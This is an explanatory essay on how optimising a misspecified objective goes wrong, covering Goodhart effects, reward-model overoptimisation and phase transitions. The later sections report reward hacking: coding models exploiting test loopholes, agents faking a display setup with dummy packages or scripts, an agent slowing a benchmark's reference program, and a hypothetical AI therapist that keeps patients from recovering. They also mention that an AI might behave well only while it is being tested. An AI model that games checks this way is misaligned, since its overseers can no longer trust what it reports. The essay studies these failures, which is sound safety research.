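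The result is less severe when people regard some states as perfect. Values are then catastrophic only if they give the wrong score to every perfect state as well as the worst one. A perfect state that kept its score of 1 would at least tie with the worst state for first place, and some optimisers would choose it. As long as people's scores take at least three different values, β must be at least (*P* + 1)/*N*, where *P* is the number of perfect states. If sending both trains straight were worth 1 instead of 0.9, one error could still allow the crash but would no longer guarantee it.

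The second result applies to a continuous world, such as one defined by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The human and agent value functions are continuous, and each runs all the way from 0 to 1. This time the researchers have a guarantee that if they pick a state at random, the chance that the two functions differ by more than a small tolerance is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can always pass, however small the tolerance and however small β. They show this by constructing an example:

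1. Start with the human value function, and trim its highest and lowest values by less than the tolerance, so that no state scores exactly 1 or 0.
2. At the worst state of all, add a spike that reaches 1.
3. At some other state, add a spike that goes down to 0, so that the function still covers the whole scale.
4. Make both spikes so thin that the chance of a random state landing on either is less than β.

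The agent's values now match human values almost everywhere, but their only maximum is at the worst state. The test misses this because it samples states at random, while the agent searches for the highest score. Suppose the world is a line and the upward spike covers a billionth of it. A million random samples would have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting the spike.

The same thinness makes the spike hard for an agent to find. An agent that also searched by random sampling would need at least a billion tries on average. Cross and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that optimising power grows without limit. Their theorem is therefore about an ideal optimiser, and a real one might never find the spike.

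A stricter guarantee would rule out the worst cases. If the agent's values were within ε of human values at *every* state, the state it ranked highest could fall short of the true best by no more than 2ε, since it could overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. Cross (2026), in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, agrees that such guarantees exclude the most severe outcomes, but doubts that anyone could provide one in practice. An error larger than ε in even a tiny region would break the guarantee, so researchers would need to be sure about every state.

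### Every attribute, wrong weights

The third result of Cross and colleagues again uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes. The agent's objective rises with every attribute that people value, and differs from true utility only in how it trades one attribute against another.

In the recommendation example, suppose that the proxy includes all four attributes but gives *A* and *B* more weight than *C* and *D*. With this budget, the highest-scoring state has attributes in proportion to their weights. If the weights are 3 to 1, the system ends at a true utility of 17.9, which is better than the start. If they are 7 to 1, it ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), which is worth 16, the same as the start. If they are 10 to 1, it ends at 15.5, which is worse than the start even though the objective omits nothing. As the weight on diversity and well-being (*C* and *D*) shrinks towards zero, the result approaches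 the 14.1 that comes from leaving them out, because omitting an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

In that example, designers could get the weights wrong by a factor of nearly seven and still end up better off, because the curved budget keeps the best state away from the corners. With a straight budget, the agent goes to a corner. Suppose two attributes share 10 units, true utility is 2*a* + *b*, and the proxy is *a* + 2*b*. The agent puts everything into *b*, for a true utility of 10, when putting everything into *a* would have given 20.

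Cross and colleagues' theorem covers any bounded set of feasible states. It relies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. An agent that values every attribute will always end up on the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any point on the frontier, some objective that rises with every attribute has its only maximum there. So the worst outcome such an objective can produce is the worst state on the frontier. For the recommendation system, that state puts the whole budget into one attribute and has a true utility of 10.

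Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At one end of the frontier, the agent serves as many meals as possible and customers have no satisfaction. An objective can reward both attributes and still have its maximum there.

Including every attribute does provide some protection. The lowest point of the frontier is usually still better than the worst feasible state. In the recommendation system example, the lowest point scores 10, while having nothing in any attribute would score zero. Such an objective can be fully catastrophic only if some state on the frontier is also at the bottom of the feasible set, meaning that no other feasible state is as low or lower on every attribute. Cross and colleagues describe feasible sets with this shape as possible but not very natural, and say the same of shapes that rule out even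 partial catastrophe.

### Possible and probable

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives exist among those that pass each test. They don't prove that training is likely to produce one, and they acknowledge that the spiked function in their proof is not particularly natural. Such an objective can exist and still be unlikely to arise. At the railway junction, suppose that one of the four scores is wrong, that the error is equally likely to affect any of them, and that the wrong score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent will then choose the crash only if the error raises the crash setting's score above 0.9. The probability of that is 2.5 per cent, which is a serious risk for a railway but far from a certainty. Real training wouldn't distribute errors so evenly, so the true figure could be much higher or much lower.

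Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. Cross explains that assuming training favours simple functions doesn't settle the question, though it would seem to count against thin spikes. A function's simplicity is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and that length depends on the programming language. The choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes. A useful estimate would need a language whose measure of simplicity matched that of a real learning algorithm.

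The argument about omitted attributes doesn't have this weakness, because Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that omits an attribute competing for the same resources as the ones it includes, however natural the proxy is. How much losing that attribute would matter is still uncertain.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values aren't like that, since people who object to one train crash will also object to the next. A second version of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats each group's value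 as independent of the rest.

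## How search selects the errors in an objective

An optimiser picks the option with the highest score, and an option can score highly because the objective overrates it. The search therefore favours errors of this kind instead of running into them by chance. The thin spike that Cross and colleagues constructed is the limiting case. In less contrived cases, the harm depends on how large the errors can get and which options they affect.

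### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased (the errors for any given option average out to zero). This is because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated.

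In the simplest case there are three options, all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker who picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. With 30 options the highest estimate averages about 2, and with a million it averages about 4.9.

Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for that average, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding an error in their simulation. If the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

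Disappointment is harmless when the options are equally good, as in the first case, but it becomes harmful when the worse options are also harder to judge. Suppose the winner of a raffle can choose either a book or one of several widgets. The book is worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has a standard deviation of 1. Each widget is worth 1, and the winner's estimate of each widget's value has a standard deviation of 4.

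A widget looks better than 10 only if its error exceeds 9, or 2.25 standard deviations, which happens about 1.2 per cent of the time. If we ignore the noise in the estimate of the book's value, the chance that none of *n* widgets looks better than the book is about 0.988ⁿ, which falls to a half at around 57 widgets. With 1,000 widgets, at least one will almost certainly look better than the book, and the best-looking one will seem to be worth about 14. The winner will then take home a widget worth 1, even though every estimate was unbiased, only because there were so many widgets.

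Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to shrink noisier estimates more. Suppose the winner believes that raffle prizes are worth 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. An estimate of 10 for the book becomes 9.2, while a noisier estimate of 14 for a widget becomes 6.3, so the winner correctly takes the book.

A widget would now have to look better than 22 to win, and a search would need about nine million widgets to have an even chance of turning one up. The remedy still fails at that point because it relies on slightly wrong beliefs about how much widgets vary in value. If those beliefs were right, a widget that looked that good would be worth as much as the book on average, but every widget is worth 1. Adjusting the estimates makes a much wider search safe, but a wide enough search will select for flaws in the adjustment too.

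### Errors in the objective itself

The raffle winner wants the right thing but misjudges how much of it each prize offers. A machine with a proxy can also have the wrong target. Optimising a proxy *U* tends to select options where *U* is higher than true utility *V*. Yudkowsky called this *Goodhart's curse*, combining the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law.

Better information fixes only the first kind of error. A machine that misjudges how many smiles a plan will produce can correct its estimate by investigating further. If its objective wrongly counts molecular faces as smiles, further investigation will only make it more certain that they are the best option.

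Goodhart's curse describes a tendency without specifying how much true utility is lost. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Some involve interfering with the cause of a correlation, or other agents exploiting the measure. Two arise from selection alone, and they have very different consequences.

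In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An option that scores 10 points above average will be about 5 points above average in true value, and the rest of its score will be noise. An option that scores 20 will still be better than one that scores 10. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact measure.

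In the *extremal* form, the relationship between proxy and goal is different at extreme values from what people observed in ordinary conditions. This can happen because designers fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases. It can also happen because the world or the measuring instrument works differently at extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

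For example, suppose the true quality of an answer that is *L* pages long is 4*L* − *L*²/2. Designers who have seen only answers of up to one page fit the rule "quality is 3.5*L*", which is never wrong by more than 0.125 in that range. True quality peaks at 8, for a four-page answer. An optimiser that can write up to ten pages will write ten, because the rule scores that answer at 35, although its true quality is −10. More testing on answers of up to one page would not have revealed a serious problem.

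In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune took neural networks that were good at recognising objects in photographs or handwritten digits, and searched for images that would score highest for each class. They used artificial evolution and gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an image in whichever direction raises the score. Many of the resulting images looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but the networks classified them as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

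The networks had been accurate on ordinary pictures, and their errors became obvious only when someone searched for images that scored highly. Yudkowsky predicted the same of Hibbard's smile recogniser. However, these were classifiers from 2015, and later systems that generate convincing faces have led to a dispute about how far the lesson extends.

### Light tails and heavy tails

Regressional errors can also cancel out all the benefit of selection if they are sometimes large enough. Whether they do depends on how quickly large errors become rare in the upper *tail* of their distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Normal distributions have light tails, but financial returns have heavy ones, so a single day can outweigh years of ordinary trading.

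Suppose true value is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with a variance of 3. The table gives the average true value of the options that reach a given score, first when the error is normal and then when it follows Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the second case, the chance of an error above *t* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*³.

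| Options scoring at least | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.03 |

At a score of 3, the two cases look almost the same. Above that, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the average true value if the errors are normal, but brings it back towards zero if they are heavy-tailed. With normal errors, a score of 10 is so rare that it most likely comes from a lucky error and real value together. With heavy-tailed errors, a single huge error is much more likely than that combination, and it is about as likely to happen to a bad option as to a good one.

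*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes for errors that are independent of true value. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to its level before selection.

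They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but they mean only that optimising loses all its benefit. An independent error can't make the selected options worse on average than a random choice. That can happen only if the error depends on true value, as in the example of the ten-page answer.

Even light-tailed errors can be harmful if they are not independent of true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is exactly right except for options whose true value is between −1 and 1. For those options, the proxy adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 requires either a true value 10 standard deviations above average or an error of about 5 standard deviations. The large error is far more likely, so very hard selection yields middling options, with a true value of at most 1.

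If the errors instead affected only options with a true value between −2 and −1, the same selection process would pick those options, and the result would be worse than choosing at random. The proxy would still be unbiased at every level of true value. A proxy is therefore not shown to be safe to optimise just because it is right on average or its errors are rarely enormous.

### When a KL penalty fails

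Developers of language models face this problem in practice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, and developers expect it to be less reliable for responses unlike those it learned from.

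The usual safeguard is to penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If *P*(*x*) is the new model's probability of producing a response *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the original model's, the KL divergence is the sum over all responses of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)). It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model often produces responses that the original almost never did. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

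Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can't guarantee good results if the reward is heavy-tailed. However small a KL divergence the developers allow, some policy (a rule for choosing responses) stays within that limit and still gets an arbitrarily high average reward.

The proof uses very rare, very large rewards. Suppose the original model's chance of getting a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new model could behave like the original almost all the time, but get a reward above 1,000 in 1 per cent of its responses instead of one in a billion. That would raise the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15 nats. If the new model instead got a reward above a million in one of every 100,000 responses, the average would again rise by about 10, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats.

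If the tail were light, with a chance e⁻ᵗ of exceeding *t*, the version with rewards above 1,000 would differ from the original model by about 10 nats, and aiming for larger rewards would not reduce that difference. If the large rewards are errors, the new model in the heavy-tailed case is hardly any more useful than the original, since it behaves the same way 99.999 per cent of the time.

This shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during ordinary penalised training. They also proved that in the opposite case, where true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty allows true value to grow without limit.

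To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process) and 16,000 short responses from a chat model. The score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence from this search 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so rare, enormous rewards could still exist elsewhere.

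Another option is to cap the reward so it can't have a heavy tail. This works when the very high rewards are errors, but it creates a new misspecification when they are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Over-optimised reward models

Experiments had already shown that optimising a reward model too far makes results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against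 each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score *R* closely followed these formulas:

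- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the strength of the penalty). α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly they run out. The best-of-*n* formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula falls more gradually and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

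The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula held, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the gold score peaked. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

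Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such noise a higher proxy score always means a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, a proxy might learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models produce very long answers when short ones would have been better.

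Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later. They argued that if reward models have light-tailed errors and are still over-optimised, the errors probably depend on true value. But they also said that OpenAI's models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

The gold model was itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiments did not measure any mismatch between its scores and what people want. The models were also too weak to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

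### Later revisions

Some newer training methods learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model as the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation still occurs with these methods, and that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern of rising proxy scores and eventually falling quality as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

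Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence.

The rule comes from a simple model in which the possible responses have independent, normally distributed rewards. Choosing the best of *N* responses gains an amount roughly proportional to √(log *N*). A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and provides no information about the others, so even a perfect chooser can't gain more than it would by choosing the best of 2*M* responses. The KL limit also caps the gain, at an amount proportional to √*K*.

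To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, and held for noisy labels and different optimisation methods.

If the rule is right, it takes far more data to make further optimisation worthwhile. Doubling the gain would require four times the logarithm of *M*, so someone with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The rule also implies that developers should let *K* grow no faster than log *M*. With 300,000 comparisons, log *M* is about 12.6 nats, and the useful limit may be lower because not every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The gain given by the formula levels off beyond that limit, and the formula does not predict how far true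 reward might fall.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this point can't be known without a mathematical description of the gap between what developers intend and what a system has learned. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

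Gao and colleagues predicted how gold scores would behave at distances they had not yet tested, but they needed measured gold scores to fit their curves. Aouad and colleagues' rule needs less information, but it assumes independent rewards, and its test also relied on a gold model. Both results suggest that over-optimisation is regular enough to forecast when developers can measure true reward at least some of the time. For a new and much more capable system whose true reward nobody can measure, Maier and colleagues' conclusion is still hard to avoid.

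### Rewarding a means as an end

An error doesn't have to be large, or even random, to do serious damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine objectives that give a little credit for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Their example is an agent that moves between three states:

1. In the *common state* the reward is 0. The agent can stay or try to move on, but each attempt has only a small chance ε of success.
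2. At the *instrumental goal*, a necessary step on the way, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. At the *terminal goal* the reward is a large number *M*. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose *M* is 1,000 and ε is 1 per cent. An agent that always tries to move spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 999 every 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step, which is the best it can do.

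Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 50 instead of −1. This 50 is 5 per cent of the reward for the terminal goal. An agent that keeps moving earns 1,050 in proxy reward every 102 steps, or about 10.3 per step, while one that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there earns 50 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, any proxy reward above 9.9 for the instrumental goal has the same result.

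The reason is partly geometric. Long-run average reward is a linear function of the share of time the agent spends in each state. The possible shares form a triangle, so the best policy is at a corner. Because the terminal goal is so hard to revisit, the triangle is very flat, and a slight tilt in the objective is enough to move the maximum from the best corner to the worst. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, the agent ends up at the worst corner if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

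Reward models can easily learn this confusion from human choices. A person comparing two short clips of an agent may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, even if nothing has been achieved yet. A standard learning method treats that preference as evidence that the position is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps in this way, and the method has unlimited data of the right kind, the learned reward will exactly match each state's prospects, apart from a constant. More data of the same kind would not help, because the method rests on a wrong assumption about what the choices mean.

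Their theorem applies only to the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. They point to a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

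They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A system that had learned to value those first short successes might keep repeating them, because a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more reward. A provider who noticed this could correct it, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

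## Why designers do not see the maximum coming

A therapist program that endlessly repeats its patients' first small successes is much harder to foresee than to imagine once someone has described it. Options that are both odd and bad rarely come to mind. A capable optimiser also considers more options than anyone can list, and some become available only as its abilities grow. Ordinary testing can miss a bad option because it is rare.

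### Options that never come to mind

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for how much better it became at compressing its sensory data. Compressing data means using patterns in it to store it in fewer bits. For example, someone who knows the laws of planetary motion can replace pages of recorded positions with a few equations and starting values. Schmidhuber expected this reward to motivate the AI to do science and create art.

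In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested another way for the AI to gain compression. It could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a random key, and later reveals the key. Suppose the stream is a million zeros and the key is 256 bits long. Until the AI has the key, the encrypted stream looks random and takes about a million bits to store. Once it has the key, it needs only a few hundred bits, plus a program for the cipher, which it stores once. The AI has gained nearly a million bits of compression without learning anything about the world, and it can repeat this as fast as its hardware allows.

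In the three-part schema, option *a* is doing art and science. It scored highest among the options Schmidhuber considered, and he was right that it is good. Option *b* is the encrypting device, which scores far higher but is nearly worthless. Schmidhuber knew a great deal about compression, and the device needs no exotic technology, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why he overlooked it.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of oversight *missing the weird alternative*. He suggests that people with a goal look for ways to reach it that are normal and that they would be happy with. Dynamite never occurs to someone struggling with a stuck jar. This filter saves time in everyday life, but a machine that searches only for a high score doesn't have it.

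In *What Comes to Mind?* (2018), Bear, Bensinger and colleagues found a filter of this sort when they asked people for the first number that came to mind for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Other people estimated the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the typical first answer fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

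In a second experiment, 400 people learned about a made-up hobby called "flubbing". They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it, with a health grade for each amount. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes when long sessions were healthy and 34 when they were unhealthy, although both groups had seen the same times. A model that multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was fitted the answers better than a model that added the two. If the multiplying model is right, an option that is a tenth as common and a tenth as good comes to mind about a hundredth as often. Molecular smiley faces are both unheard of and terrible, so they would hardly ever come to mind.

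*Inverse option generation*, a psychology paper, describes earlier research that found the same preference for common and valuable options when people think of solutions to problems. Solving problems is closer to a designer's situation, but none of this work asked people to predict how a machine would pursue an objective. People can deliberately search by someone else's standards, as chess players do when they look for an opponent's best move. But chess players are familiar with their opponent's goal, and nobody has met an agent whose only goal was smiles.

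Some designers may not search at all. Once they have shown that making people happy would produce smiles, they stop, without asking whether anything else would produce more. Yudkowsky adds that people attached to a noble goal may resist the objection even after someone describes option *b* to them. His evidence for these habits is mostly a handful of proposals that he criticised himself, so we can't infer from it how common the habits are.

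### More options than anyone can list

A designer without these habits would still have too many plans to check. If a plan has 20 steps with ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and reviewing one per second would take about three trillion years. An optimiser can't check them all either, but it can move from one high-scoring plan to the next and reach plans the designer would never have thought of.

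The optimiser's exact choice is hard to predict, just as Magnus Carlsen's next chess move is. Anyone who could always predict his moves could play as well as he does. His supporters can still predict that he will win, which is what they want. Designers who use a proxy can predict only that the proxy score will be high. Whether true utility will also be high depends on details of the plan that they can't predict.

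This uncertainty matters less in chess, where the rules restrict the options and no move can affect anything outside the game, than on an ordinary computer, where there are many ways to produce a given result. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an AI agent has to set up a virtual display, and a test checks that a standard command reports three screen resolutions. Agents instructed to look for shortcuts found three ways to cheat. They installed empty software packages with the right names, ran a dummy process under the right name, or replaced the command with a script that printed the three resolutions.

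### Options that arrive later

The Arbital page *context disaster* argues that an AI's good behaviour in development may not last, even if the way it makes decisions never changes. This answers an objection to forecasts of catastrophe, put by Danaher, that engineers should be able to ensure an AI is safe by testing it rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it, which would make prediction unnecessary.

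Suppose *V* is zero if nobody runs the AI. During development, the option with the highest *U* has a *V* above zero, so the AI is beneficial. Later the AI becomes more capable and has more options, and the one with the highest *U* now has a *V* below zero. This has the same form as an unforeseen maximum, except that the options available in development take the place of the options the designer thought of. Designers who rely on experiments rather than their imagination can therefore also fail to foresee the maximum.

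The page compares the two stages to two barrels. Random draws from one barrel support statistical conclusions about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from the other. Any two situations differ somehow, so the argument needs a specific reason to think the difference matters. New options are one such reason. Another is that a sufficiently clever AI might behave well only because it knew people were testing it, but the argument from new options doesn't require deception.

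The earlier example of answers scored by length shows how reassuring development can be. An optimiser that can write only one page produces an answer with a quality of 3.5. Quality rises to 6 at two pages, 7.5 at three and 8 at four, so a developer has good reason to continue, but every page after the fourth lowers the quality.

### Sudden drops in true reward

The decline in that example is gradual, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it can also be sudden. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on nine proxies in four simulated environments. Some proxies gave the right factors the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and some covered only part of the area that mattered. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' abilities, mainly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

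| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, agents of different sizes controlled cars joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The true goal was mainly to keep journeys short, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

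A made-up example shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and letting one more car in would slow all 21 cars to 22 metres per second. If that car stays stopped on the slip road, its passengers never arrive, but the average speed of the 21 cars is 23.8 metres per second, which is higher than if it had joined.

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions* and conclude that extrapolating from past trends is not enough to keep a system safe. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most environments, so a positive correlation does not show that a proxy is safe either. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one test, where chance is 50 per cent.

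Not all of these failures were clearly bad. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward was cost, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Many patients would prefer the proxy. The larger pandemic agents kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, and did worse only on a measure of political cost. The three traffic cases are therefore the most convincing sudden failures. In *Riverraid*, larger agents rewarded for surviving without shooting generally flew better and earned more points, the true reward.

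### Tests on language models

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter language model for coding through training that rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that counted as equal to any correct answer. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86 per cent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 per cent around training step 100, then fell to 12 per cent. Cheating did not reach a quarter of solutions until around step 164.

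Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. The model became good at answering all three questions about 40 training steps before it began to cheat frequently. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5 per cent of the time, those that answered well were cheating in 37 per cent of solutions after another 20 steps, compared with 5 per cent for those that answered badly. Developers may therefore get some warning of a sudden failure, although Beigi and colleagues already knew which loopholes to ask about.

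They also switched the model to the complete tests after it had learned to cheat. Cheating fell from 40 per cent of solutions to 3 per cent, but the model still answered the questions about cheating just as well. When they restored the loopholes 80 steps later, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps. Anyone who had observed the model only under the complete tests would have thought it no longer tended to cheat.

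This experiment varied the amount of training, not the size of the model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents built on different models, using 30 tasks that ranged from a small data parser to a whole operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores.

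But the gap grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary bad programming, which would also explain why stronger models have smaller gaps. Their result therefore doesn't show that a stronger model would avoid exploiting a loophole it had found.

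Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two closely related DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version given further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this suggestive evidence about one model family and warns against inferring a general effect of scale. These experiments show that more optimisation can turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one, but they do not show that greater ability always does so.

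### What random tests miss

A bad option may also be available throughout testing without anyone finding it. Cross and colleagues' spiked function is an extreme case. More generally, if *n* independent random tests find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, about 3,000 of every million options an optimiser considers would be failures, and just one of them would be enough to cause harm if it had the highest score.

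Deliberate attempts to find a flaw can miss it too. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the model's program, so an agent can raise its score by making the reference program slower. One agent made the reference program do pointless calculations before each timed run, and the benchmark recorded the agent's program as 93,862 times faster.

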